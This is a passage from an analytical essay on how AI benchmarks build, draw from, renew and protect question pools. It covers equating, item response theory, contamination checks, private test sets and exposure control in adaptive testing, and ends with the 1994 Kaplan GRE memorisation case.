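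Many benchmarks don't meet the conditions behind these figures. The formulas require a random sample, but *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their questions, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The questions must also be independent. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error for one Anthropic model, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Solomon Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are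 40% to 60% too small.

### Putting different draws on one scale

Two models tested on the same day can answer the same questions from the pool. Comparing models is harder when a new one comes out after the benchmark has retired the questions an older one answered. Some benchmarks, such as LLMEval-Fair, report relative scores, but educational testers have been adjusting scores for longer.

Kolen (1988) illustrates the problem with two students who took different versions of a college entrance test. The student with the higher score may not be the higher achiever if that student's version was easier. Most college testing programmes therefore use equating, which adjusts scores for the difficulty of each version. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes several ways to collect the data for equating. When the groups taking the two versions differ in ability, testers include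 some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both. *equate Package Vignette*, the manual for a piece of equating software, explains that without anchor items a tester cannot tell whether higher scores come from a more able group or an easier test.

Suppose last year's model scored 50% on both the old questions and 20 anchor questions, while this year's model scores 60% on the new questions and 50% on the same anchors. Since the two models did equally well on the anchors, the simplest explanation is that the new questions are about ten points easier and the new model is no better than the old one.

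But 20 anchors and two models are too few. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their anchor scores has a standard error of 11 points, compared with 7.1 for the difference between scores on two separate draws of 100 questions. If both draws were random samples from one pool, relying on the anchors would make the comparison less precise. Equating is more useful when many models have answered the anchors and the new questions come from different writers or sources, because those questions may be harder by much more than chance would explain.

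Item response theory makes the adjustment question by question. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains how researchers apply this theory, which comes from human testing, with language models in place of students. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a language model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on its ability θ and the question's difficulty *b*:

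chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if the question is one unit easier and falls to 27% if it is one unit harder. Suppose model A correctly answers 50% of questions with difficulty 0, and model B correctly answers 60% of questions with difficulty −1. A's ability is then 0 and B's is about −0.6. B scores higher despite its lower ability, and we would expect it to answer only 36% of A's questions correctly.

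Testers estimate each question's difficulty from the results of all the models that have answered it. A common extension multiplies θ − *b* by the question's discrimination, a number that is high if the question sharply separates strong models from weak ones. Both versions assume that a more able model has a better chance on every question, but memorisation breaks that assumption. If a weak model has memorised a hard question, it answers correctly and the calculation overestimates its ability. If many models have memorised the question, the calculation may instead underestimate the question's difficulty.

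Wang doubts that the method suits language models, citing two earlier studies in which it worked poorly. When a model's answers vary a lot between attempts, it is hard to estimate the model's ability from a few questions, or a question's difficulty from a few answers.

ForecastBench needed some adjustment of this kind because it poses about 500 new questions every two weeks. Its models estimate the probability of future events, so no answers exist to leak. The standard measure of such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, wrote that ranking forecasters by plain Brier scores stopped working once they were answering different questions. ForecastBench therefore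 adopted a correction, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives as

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of this question + average difficulty

A model that gives a 70% probability to an event that then happens has a Brier score of 0.09. If the question has a difficulty of 0.20 and the average difficulty is 0.15, the adjusted score is 0.09 − (0.20 − 0.15) = 0.04. For questions from prediction markets, difficulty is based on the market's Brier score. For questions that a program generates from databases, a regression estimates difficulty from the forecasters' results, much as Castillo's regression did for animals and vehicles. In March 2026 ForecastBench switched to an index on which higher is better, but it still calculates the index from the adjusted scores.

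An adjustment like this depends on a chain of comparisons. In 2025 GPT-4.5 had an adjusted score of 0.101, while superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, had 0.081. The superforecasters had answered their questions in July 2024, seven months before GPT-4.5 came out, and the two had no questions in common. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison relied entirely on other models to connect the two. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* raises the same objection. The objection is correct, though Good Judgment works with superforecasters and so has an interest in the result.

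Adding or subtracting the same amount for every model can also be too simple. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compares seven AI systems on two versions of a test by the research group METR. The test estimates how long a task each system can complete, measured by the time the task would take a person. If one system could handle tasks twice as long as another on the old version, the ratio on the new version was about 2.3, though with only seven systems the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6. The paper recommends that the systems or questions shared between versions span the whole range of earlier scores. Systems with similar scores could show that a new version is harder, but they would show little about whether it widens the gaps between models.

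### The price of reusing questions

Anchors have to appear in at least two tests, which gives developers time to learn them. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes the dilemma: people remember reused questions, but if testers change the questions, the same score no longer stands for the same ability.

A leaked anchor also does more damage than an ordinary leaked question. Suppose two models can each solve 50% of unseen questions, and the newer one takes a test of 80 new questions and 20 anchors. If it has memorised five of the anchors, it will score 62.5% on the anchors on average. Its overall score rises by only 2.5 points, to 52.5%, but a tester who equates the scores using the anchors will rate it 12.5 points better than the older model. The leak has five times the effect because the anchors are a fifth of the test but determine the whole adjustment.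 If most new models have memorised those five anchors, the new questions will look harder than they are, and all the new models will get too much credit.

Testers can watch for this by comparing each model's results on the anchors and the new questions. A model that leads only on the anchors has probably seen them. Testers can also retire each anchor after its second use and link every test only to the one before it, but small errors then build up. If each link has an independent error of 3 points, a comparison across four links has an error of 6 points. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) proposes calculating each link many times with different plausible question difficulties, so that the final results include this uncertainty.

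AI testers can also run last year's model on this year's questions. Schools can't do the equivalent, because last year's students have changed since their exam. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models to link separate sets of questions, noting that models don't tire or improve with practice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts different benchmarks on one scale, which lets people compare models that have never taken the same test.

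If the tester links the results by running old models on the new test, every question can be new. In the example of 100 questions, this also lowers the standard error of the comparison from 7.1 points to 5. The tester has to pay for the extra runs, and can do this only while the old models are still available.

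## How are question pools built, drawn from and renewed?

Running old models on new questions makes a fair comparison possible, but it requires a supply of new questions. For LLMEval-Fair, which tested nearly 60 models between 2023 and 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai assembled a pool of more than 220,000 exam questions in Chinese and drew a separate set of 1,000 for each model.

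### From exam papers to a random draw

*LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from Chinese university exam papers. About two-thirds of the questions came from postgraduate entrance exams and the rest from undergraduate finals. Scripts split the papers into single questions, and two annotators with training in the subject checked each one, leaving 78,009 questions.

A language model then expanded these into 228,604 questions, mostly by splitting them. A multiple-choice question with four options became four questions, each asking whether one of the options was right. One original question asks for the largest possible number of nodes in a certain binary tree (a branching data structure) and offers 39, 52, 111 and 119. Anyone who knows the answer is 111 can answer all four new versions, so the smaller total of 78,009 is a better guide to how much the pool covers.

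To check whether rewriting the questions changed the results, Zhang and colleagues gave five models matched sets of original and rewritten questions. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, and their average score was only 0.6 points lower on the rewritten questions. But with five models, the 95% confidence interval for that change runs from −5.4 to +4.1 points, and individual models' scores changed a lot. OpenAI's o3-mini trailed GPT-4o by 9.8 points on the original questions and by 0.7 on the rewritten ones. Each draw mixes original and rewritten questions, so the proportions matter for a model like o3-mini.

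The draw is stratified, so the program picks questions at random to fill a quota for each discipline. It takes about 100 questions from each of ten disciplines, matching the pool's mix of question types and specialities within each one. Half the eligible questions are medical, so a simple random draw would be lopsided, with about 505 of 1,000 questions on medicine and 5 on military science. Quotas also reduce sampling error by making draws more alike.

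The quotas quickly use up the questions in small subjects. The pool has 109,974 medical questions but only 1,187 on military science, and every run needs about 100 from each subject. Each model took at least three runs, so 59 models needed about 17,700 military science questions, and each question must have been used about 15 times on average. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that prevents reuse within or across sessions, but in military science that can only be true within a single model's sessions.

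A company with many models can therefore see a large share of the questions in small subjects. OpenAI's ten models in the study would together have received about 95% of the military questions and under 3% of the medical ones, if no model received the same question twice and the draws for different models were independent. The random draw made the medical questions hard to predict, but OpenAI could in principle have collected almost all of the military ones.

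### Who handles the questions?

LLMEval-Fair requires each request for a question to carry a signed token that names the user and session and expires after a set time. The server counts how many questions it has allocated, how many are awaiting an answer and how many are complete, so nobody can request extra questions or resubmit an answer. Models must answer in a fixed order. The server removes the answer and any explanation from each question before sending it.

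These measures stop outsiders from taking questions from the pool and stop participants from picking easy ones. They can't stop a model's provider from reading the questions, since the model has to receive them. GPT-4o marked the responses using instructions that included both the question and the correct answer, so OpenAI's servers handled the answer to every question it marked. A benchmark that uses another company's model as a judge is trusting that company with its answers, though whether OpenAI could keep or use the material depends on its data terms.

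GPT-4o was a good marker by the study's main measure. Its agreement with human experts, after allowing for chance, was about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.4 to 0.5 for two other models. It gave OpenAI's models an average of 2.47 marks out of 3, while the three judges together gave them 2.39. The difference is equivalent to 2.7 points out of 100, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode, though Zhang and colleagues call such differences negligible. GPT-4o may have marked every model generously, which would not affect the ranking.

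### How well does the ranking hold up?

Because one draw can be harder than another, LLMEval-Fair also reports a relative score:

relative score = 100 × the model's score / the best model's score on the same questions

ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro scored highest, with 93.67 points. If it had answered every draw, dividing each model's score by Doubao's score on the same draw would remove much of the effect of a hard draw. But the relative scores on the published leaderboard are the models' own scores divided by 93.67, even for GPT-4, which was tested in the first half of 2023, almost two years before Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro came out. Dividing every score by the same number can't correct for differences between draws and doesn't change the ranking.

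To see whether the order was stable, Zhang and colleagues tested five models on three draws of 1,000 questions, one of 2,000 and one of 4,000. The models finished in the same order all five times, but this was an easy result to get because neighbours in the ranking differed by at least 2.6 points on average. GPT-4o's relative score still rose from 88.08 on the first draw to 91.50 on the third, so a new draw could easily swap DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3-235B, which are only 0.05 points apart on the full leaderboard.

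Doubao's relative score was 100 in every draw because the calculation divides its score by itself, so its zero variance is not evidence of stability. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless give that zero variance as one reason for making Doubao the reference. The other four models all had their lowest relative scores on the first draw, which suggests that Doubao did unusually well on those questions. The leaderboard shows the four models' first-draw scores (to within 0.01 points) instead of an average. Averaging the three draws of 1,000 questions would raise GPT-4o's score from 88.1 to 89.9.

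Zhang and colleagues also compared their ranking with those from two older public benchmarks, C-Eval and AGIEval, and took the differences as a sign that contamination had distorted the older tests. The rank correlations were between 0.66 and 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But they are based on six models, and none is statistically significant (p = 0.11 to 0.16). With so few models, a correlation of 0.66 is compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to almost perfect agreement. The ranks listed in the study also give somewhat different correlations, 0.60 for C-Eval and 0.89 for AGIEval as a whole. Even a clear disagreement could be explained without contamination, since the three benchmarks cover different material.

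A more direct test looked for memorised text. The researchers blanked out part of 1,000 questions from each benchmark and gave the models three attempts to fill each gap. These are the numbers of successful completions:

| Model | AGIEval (English) | AGIEval (Chinese) | C-Eval | LLMEval-Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97 | 153 | 136 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 179 | 248 | 224 | 179 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 66 | 105 | 117 | 76 |
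| o3-mini | 58 | 74 | 45 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 86 | 62 | 48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55 | 77 | 72 | 36 |
| Average | 85 | 124 | 109 | 82 |

The models completed slightly more of the public Chinese questions than of the private ones, about 3 to 4 more in every 100. This would be expected if some of the public text had been in their training data. The gap almost disappears for English AGIEval. Claude Sonnet 4 completed as many private questions as English AGIEval ones, and o3-mini completed more private questions than questions from any public set.

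The 8% success rate on the private questions could mean that some had leaked, but some blanks are also easy to guess. The researchers kept their collection private, but universities had already used the questions in exams, and copies may have been online for years.

Zhang and colleagues link memorisation to ranking by claiming that Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao-1.5-Pro, the two models they think C-Eval ranked too high, also had the highest completion rates. But in their own figures, DeepSeek-V3 completed more C-Eval questions than Doubao did, and C-Eval ranked it two places lower than LLMEval-Fair did.

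The case for the pool's design is stronger than this evidence suggests, because questions drawn at random from a large stock are hard to prepare for whether or not the older benchmarks were contaminated. That protection depended on the stock staying private, so it ended when the researchers published all of it.

### Replacing questions on a schedule

A pool built from old exam papers may contain questions that were in a model's training data. Rotation, or retiring questions and adding new ones, can avoid this if the new questions come from material that didn't exist when the model was trained.

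Colin White and colleagues launched LiveBench in June 2024 with about 1,000 questions on mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. They based many of the questions on recent mathematics competitions, news articles, research papers and datasets, and marked answers against fixed solutions, so they didn't need a model as a judge. They planned to update the questions every month and renew the whole benchmark about every six months. Updates came in July and August 2024, but the next two came in November 2024 and April 2025.

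White and colleagues also delay publishing the newest questions. The November 2024 update had 300 unpublished questions, so about 70% of the benchmark was public. By the formula in the previous section, a model that solves 40% of unseen questions and has memorised everything public would average 82% (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4). Partial renewal therefore still allows scores to be greatly inflated if developers train on each release as it appears.

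Whether a question is new depends on the model as well as the date. A competition problem published in March is new to a model whose training data ended in January, but a model whose data ended in June may have already seen it, which would give it an advantage on the same test. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, records when each problem first appeared so that testers can score a model only on problems published after its training data ended. As a result, models with different cut-off dates are scored on different sets of questions.

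*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) describes LiveCodeBench's rolling release as ruling out leakage by construction. This is true of the exact problem if its recorded date is right, but a new competition problem can still reuse an old idea. Developers can also guess where LiveBench's next questions will come from, because its sources are known. Renewal by date gives a benchmark some new questions, but they are much more predictable than a random draw from a secret pool.

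EsoLang-Bench started with a different kind of protection. Its 80 programming problems are ordinary, such as encoding a message with a Caesar cipher, but the model has to solve them in one of five deliberately awkward languages. In Whitespace, for example, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The strongest models Sharma and Chopra tested solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but the best result in any of the five awkward languages was 11.2%.

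Sharma and Chopra argue that developers have no economic reason to train on languages that almost nobody uses. This is probably true while the benchmark is obscure, but once a test becomes famous, developers have a reason to train for it even if there is no market for the task itself. Google, for example, has used images of pelicans on bicycles in its publicity.

The original problems and their test cases are all public, so none are held in reserve. The refresh plan would bring in new private problems every six months, with the first set due in November 2026, and would withhold results for individual problems. Withholding those results keeps developers from seeing which problems their model got wrong. It also prevents outsiders from estimating how hard each problem is, which they would need to know to compare scores from different sets.

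That comparison would be difficult in any case. When the models had a single attempt at each program, with or without worked examples, they solved problems only in the easiest of the four difficulty levels, which has 20 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 8.8% in the language Befunge-98 by solving 7 of them. If a refresh replaced those 20 with another 20 of the same average difficulty, chance alone would typically move the score by about 2.7 points. Testing the new problems in Python would not help match their difficulty to that of the old ones, because the best models solve every problem in Python.

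The pool should take little work to maintain, because each problem consists of a description and six input-output pairs, and the same problem works in all five languages.

### Splitting the pool

A benchmark can publish part of its pool and keep another part hidden instead of renewing everything. Outsiders can then study the public questions, and a model that does much better on them than on the hidden ones may have overfitted to them.

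Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro, a set of 1,865 programming tasks, in three parts. The public part has 731 tasks from open-source projects. Scale AI holds back another 858 tasks from open-source projects to check later whether models have overfitted to the public ones. The remaining 276 come from the private code of start-up companies, and Scale AI publishes models' scores on these but not the tasks.

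When the benchmark came out in September 2025, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the commercial ones. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. If the tasks are treated as independent, GPT-5's drop is about three standard errors and Claude's just under two. As with the altered DeepSWE tasks, the commercial tasks may have been harder. Start-ups' private code may differ from open-source code in ways unrelated to memorisation. The 858 held-out tasks would make a better comparison because they come from the same kind of project as the public ones.

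The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that sets visual reasoning puzzles, keeps its hidden puzzles at two levels of secrecy. Its ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, launched in 2025, has a public training set and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each, one public, one semi-private and one private. The foundation uses the semi-private set to test commercial models over the internet, so the companies that run those models receive the puzzles. It keeps the private set for a competition in which entrants hand over their programs, which run without internet access so that the puzzles never leave the test machine.

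The second arrangement is much safer, but the leading companies won't hand over their best models to be run on someone else's computers. For those models, a tester has to accept something like the semi-private set or do without a result.

Small hidden sets are also poor at detecting overfitting. In December 2024 the foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on the predecessor, ARC-AGI-1. The model solved 82.8% of 400 public puzzles and 75.7% of 100 semi-private ones. The standard error of that 7.1-point gap is about 4.7 points, so chance could explain it. With two sets of 120 puzzles and a model that solves half of them, a gap has to reach about 13 points to be two standard errors wide. The model would have to memorise the answers to about 31 of the 120 public puzzles to produce a gap that large on average.

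### Artificial Analysis hides more of its index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, bases its Intelligence Index on a weighted average of separate tests rather than a single pool. Some of the tests are its own and others come from other organisations. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the weight of private, held-out material from 20% to 40% to make it harder for laboratories to game the evaluations. It soon raised the weight again by adding a held-out set of office automation tasks made with the software company Zapier, as a post archived by The Code shows. It launched version 5 on 27 October and announced, in a notice on its page *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), that most of the index rested on private datasets for the first time.

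The weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* show where that majority comes from:

| Test | Questions or tasks | Weight | What the public can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 91 | 15% | Tasks, apart from a sample |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 132 | 15% | Tasks |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 3,000 | 15% | Questions |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 40 | 10% | Answers |
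| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 657 | 5% | Tasks |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15% | Nothing |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 66 | 10% | Nothing |
| HLE-Diamond (hard academic questions) | 1,000 | 10% | Nothing |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 100 | 5% | Nothing |

The hidden material adds up to 60% counting CritPt, where only the answers are hidden, and 50% without it. Hidden answers are weaker protection than hidden questions, because a developer who has the questions can pay experts to solve them.

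After the change, IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report, put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, the highest among models whose developers publish their weights (the numbers that make up a model) or had promised to. The gap between the leader and the best open model was therefore 12 points, up from 3 on the previous version. The best models whose weights were already available, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. IT之家 concluded that the new index had removed points that some models owed to optimisation on public questions.

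The scores on individual tests give that conclusion little support. Kimi trailed furthest on two public tests, scoring 37% on HLE-Diamond against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. HLE-Diamond alone accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points between Kimi and Claude (a 31-point gap at 10% weight). On FrontierCode 2.0, which is private, DeepSeek scored 28% and Kimi 25.5%, while two closed models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Luna, scored 25.7% and 25.2%.

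Some evidence points the other way. Kimi led all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is public, and was one of the two models that did much worse on altered DeepSWE tasks. But version 5 also introduced harder tests and new weights, so the gap could have widened because of difficulty, subject matter or secrecy. Artificial Analysis could separate these causes by writing public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty and comparing each model's scores on the two sets.

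New models also make changes in the rankings harder to interpret. In early September, Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh among the laboratories. The day after version 5 appeared, it ranked Google's newly released Gemini 4 Carbon first. A reader comparing the September and late October rankings could not attribute Google's six-place rise to the private questions.

The new tests are semi-private, like ARC Prize's middle set, because a closed model's developer receives every task the model attempts. AA-Briefcase also uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to mark answers, and each marking request includes the task and one of the criteria for a good answer. AutomationBench-AA avoids exposing tasks through marking by using a program to check the results.

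A tester can keep questions from an open model's developer by running the model on computers the developer doesn't control, but a closed model's developer could see the questions during testing. Reusing the same private tasks could therefore gradually help developers of closed models more than those of open ones. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same tasks, so differences between draws don't affect its comparisons, but after the first run a closed model's developer could know the tasks in advance.

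### What outsiders can check, and what upkeep costs

These designs differ in how much they provide of each kind of protection from the previous section (breadth, unpredictability and reserve). They also differ in how much chance they give outsiders to find mistakes.

| Benchmark | Who sees unpublished questions | What outsiders can check | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMEval-Fair, while private | Its staff, providers of tested models, the judge's provider | The method and the scores | Breadth and unpredictability, with reserve in the large subjects |
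| LiveBench | Its staff and providers of tested models | Every question, after a delay | Breadth, with reserve in the newest questions |
| EsoLang-Bench, as planned | Its staff and providers of tested models | The original problems and overall scores | Reserve after each refresh |
| SWE-bench Pro | Scale AI, the start-ups for their own code, providers of models tested on hidden tasks | The public tasks | Breadth, with reserve in the hidden parts |
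| ARC-AGI-2 | Providers for the semi-private set, no entrant or provider for the private set | The public puzzles | Reserve, strongest in the private set |
| Artificial Analysis's index | Providers of tested models and of some judges | The method, the public tests and a sample of private tasks | Breadth across subjects, with reserve until developers see the tasks |

Testers make mistakes, and these are harder to catch when the questions are private. In September Artificial Analysis corrected errors and ambiguities in the answer key of one of its tests, and repaired another that had been failing correct programs for being slow. Any developer whose model loses marks unfairly on a public test can find the fault and complain, but often only the organisation that wrote the answer key can notice a mistake in a private one.

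The Fudan group published unusually detailed costs. It paid people $48,700 to collect and check the questions (62 cents per original question) and $10,000 to mark answers by hand to test the judge. Running the models cost more than $5,000. Exam papers are a cheap source because lecturers have already written the questions. For AA-Briefcase, industry experts had to invent business projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of source files, which may be one reason it has only 91 tasks.

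Renewal repeats much of that expense. LiveBench can get raw material from competitions and newspapers at little cost, but someone still has to turn it into questions and check the answers. A hidden programming task needs a code base that models haven't seen, a working test environment and a correct solution. If the tester also reruns old models to link one set of questions to the next, the cost depends on which models are rerun. IT之家 reports that version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index cost 96 cents a task to run on GPT-6.1 Terra and $13.04 on Claude Fable 5.1.

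LiveBench delays publishing its questions, which partly reconciles secrecy with outside checks. The questions count towards scores while they are unpublished, and other people can look for errors after they are released. Each release uses up questions, so a benchmark can do this regularly only if it has the resources to keep replacing them.

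## What goes wrong when the pool is small?

A pool that nobody refills loses some of its reserve with every run. Suppose it holds *N* questions and each run draws *n* of them at random. A particular question stays out of one draw with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and out of *r* independent draws with probability (1 − *n*/*N*)ʳ. The expected number of questions that have come up at least once is therefore

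questions exposed = *N*[1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ʳ]

If each test draws 20 questions at random from a pool of 100, ten runs expose about 89 of them. The first run exposes 20, the second adds about 16, and the tenth adds fewer than three because few unexposed questions are left. An eleventh test will contain only about two questions that no earlier model has received.

| Runs | Pool of 100, 20 per run | Pool of 220,000, 1,000 per run |
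|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 49% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 89% | 4.5% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 13% |
| 180 | 100% | 56% |

The larger pool is about the size of LLMEval-Fair's, and 180 runs is enough to test 60 models three times each. A developer with one model in the study would have seen 1.4% of such a pool, a developer with ten models 13%, and all the developers together 56%. The combined share is the relevant figure if the questions spread between developers, and each developer's own share is if they don't.

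The share of questions one developer has seen and the share all developers have seen together are much further apart in the small pool. If ten developers have each tested one model, each has seen 20 questions and together they have seen 89. By the earlier formula for memorised questions, a model that solves 40% of unseen questions would average 52% after training on the 20 its own developer has seen, and 94% after training on all 89.

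### How much do two tests have in common?

A developer who has kept the questions from one test has an advantage on the next test only if some of those questions reappear. The average overlap, the share of one test's questions that also appear in another, depends on how evenly the tester uses the pool.

Let *e* be a question's exposure rate, the share of runs in which it appears. Two independent tests both contain that question with probability *e*². Adding up *e*² over the whole pool gives the expected number of shared questions, and dividing by *n* gives the average overlap. The exposure rates must average *n*/*N*, because each test has *n* places to fill. Since the average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance,

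average overlap = *n*/*N* + (*N*/*n*) × variance of the exposure rates

Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, derived this result for fixed-length tests. If every question has the same exposure rate, the variance is zero and the overlap is *n*/*N*, the lowest possible value. Two tests of 20 questions from a pool of 100 then share four on average. Chang and Zhang (2002), in *Hypergeometric Family and Item Overlap Rates in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, proved that the number of shared questions follows a hypergeometric distribution, with a standard deviation of 1.6 in this example.

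Suppose that 20 of the 100 questions each appear in half of all tests, and the other 80 each appear in one test in eight. Every test still has 20 questions on average, but the variance of the exposure rates is 0.0225 and the overlap rises from 20% to 31%. A pool of 64 questions would give the same overlap if the tester used every question equally often.

Real exams have drawn on their pools at least this unevenly. Wainer (2000), in *CATs*, looked back on a decade of computerised exams and reported that 15% to 20% of a pool commonly supplied more than half the questions people received.

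### Why adaptive tests wear out their best questions

The exams Wainer described were adaptive. After each answer, an adaptive test re-estimates the test-taker's ability and picks a question that should reveal the most about it. In the version of item response theory that includes discrimination, a question provides

information = *a*² × *p*(1 − *p*)

where *a* is its discrimination and *p* is the test-taker's chance of answering correctly. Information is highest when *p* is 50%, so the program avoids questions that are much too easy or too hard. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Twelve questions with a discrimination of 2 can be as informative as 48 with a discrimination of 1, so the program keeps choosing the same few excellent questions.

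*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* applies this method to language models with a system called ATLAS. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 5,600 usable questions, ATLAS needed an average of 41 questions per model. Its ability estimates had an average error of 0.157 relative to those from the full test, compared with 0.240 for estimates from 100 random questions.

To spread use across more questions, ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative ones at each step, but tests still overlapped by an average of 11% to 23% across five benchmarks. Using all of HellaSwag's questions equally often would give an overlap of 0.7% for tests of 41 questions and 1.8% for tests of 100. A developer who had memorised one adaptive test could expect to recognise about five to nine of the next 41 questions, compared with fewer than two of the next 100 in a random draw.

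The study also reports item exposure below 12%, but this must be an average. As described, the procedure gives every model the same first question, because it picks the one whose difficulty is closest to a starting ability estimate that all models share. The overlap figures also come from a very varied group of models. Leading models have similar abilities, so they would probably get even more of the same questions in an adaptive test.

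ATLAS used public benchmarks, where repeated exposure does little harm. It would matter more with a private pool, and adding questions would not necessarily help. Chen and colleagues cite simulations of adaptive tests in which a program chose 30 questions from a pool of 360. Without any limit on repetition, the average overlap between tests was 37%. Doubling the pool to 720 lowered it only to 34%. If all questions had been used equally often, doubling the pool would have halved the overlap, from 8.3% to 4.2%. Most of the added questions made little difference because the program kept choosing the questions it already used most, or a few new ones like them.

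Wainer reached a similar conclusion in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law* (2000). He found that with the methods then in use, a pool had to grow exponentially for its security to grow linearly, which no testing company could afford.

### Putting a cap on popular questions

Exposure control limits how often a question can appear. In the 1985 Sympson-Hetter method, the tester sets a maximum exposure rate and gives each question a probability of being asked when the program selects it. If the program skips the question, it moves on to the next most informative one. If a question would be selected in 80% of tests and the cap is 20%, its probability is 0.25. Skipping one question makes the program select others more often, so testers run repeated simulations until all the exposure rates settle near or below the cap.

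Chen and colleagues give results from 7,000 simulated tests of 20 questions, drawn from 360 school mathematics questions:

| Method of choosing questions | Average overlap | Highest exposure rate | Share of pool never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative question | 30% | 100% | 61% |
| The same, with topics balanced | 26% | 57% | 63% |
| Topics balanced and a 20% cap | 10% | 21% | 22% |
| Random choice | 6% | 6% | 0% |

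The cap helped far more than topic balancing did, but more than a fifth of the pool still went unused. *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model* found that Sympson-Hetter and other common methods used at most about 52% of a large pool, while a newer method used nearly all of it and produced the least overlap.

To benefit from a larger pool, a tester also has to lower the cap. Average overlap can never exceed the highest exposure rate. In the simulations with 30-question tests, a 10% cap brought the overlap down to 10.4% with a pool of 360 questions and 10.3% with 720. The extra 360 questions made almost no difference because the cap stayed the same. Lowering it towards 4.2%, the minimum for a 30-question test with a pool of 720, would have forced the program to use more of the extra questions.

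Capping how often each question can be used makes the test less precise, because the program has to replace some of its best questions with weaker ones. *A comparative study of item exposure control methods in computerized adaptive testing* compared five methods and found a clear trade-off between exposure control and precision. Suppose a test has 30 questions, each with a discrimination of 1.5 and a 50% chance of a correct answer. If a cap lowers the typical discrimination to 1.2, the standard error rises from 0.24 to 0.30, and the test needs 47 questions to reach the same precision as before.

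### The GRE questions that 22 people memorised

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is an admissions test for American graduate schools. In November 1993 the Educational Testing Service (ETS) introduced an adaptive version that people could take on almost any day. The paper version was given on only a few dates, with new questions each time, but everyone who took the adaptive version up to September 1994 received questions from a single pool.

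In the second half of 1994, 22 employees of Kaplan, a test-preparation company, took the adaptive GRE, according to a federal judge's ruling in the lawsuit that followed, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* (Motz, 1997). Jose Ferreira, who ran Kaplan's GRE courses, and three colleagues took it in the summer. ETS switched to a second pool at the beginning of October. Between late October and mid-November, Ferreira sent three more people, and the lists of questions they brought back overlapped heavily. Kaplan then recruited another 15 around the country and compiled about 200 questions then in use.

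Eighteen of the 22 had seen the second pool. Each of them had to remember only about 11 questions that the others had missed.

The share of the pool Kaplan recovered is less certain. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reported Kaplan's claim that it had 70% to 80% of the questions. If that was 200 questions, the pool held roughly 250 to 290. But in The Dartmouth's *Computerized GRE halted* (1995), Ferreira said ETS had expanded the pool from 600 questions to 1,000 after the first complaint, and 200 is only a third of 600. Both claims could be roughly true if the 200 were the most frequently used questions and made up 70% to 80% of what a typical student saw, which would fit the uneven use Wainer described. Ferreira may also have counted more than one pool. Both figures came from Kaplan, which had an interest in making the problem look serious.

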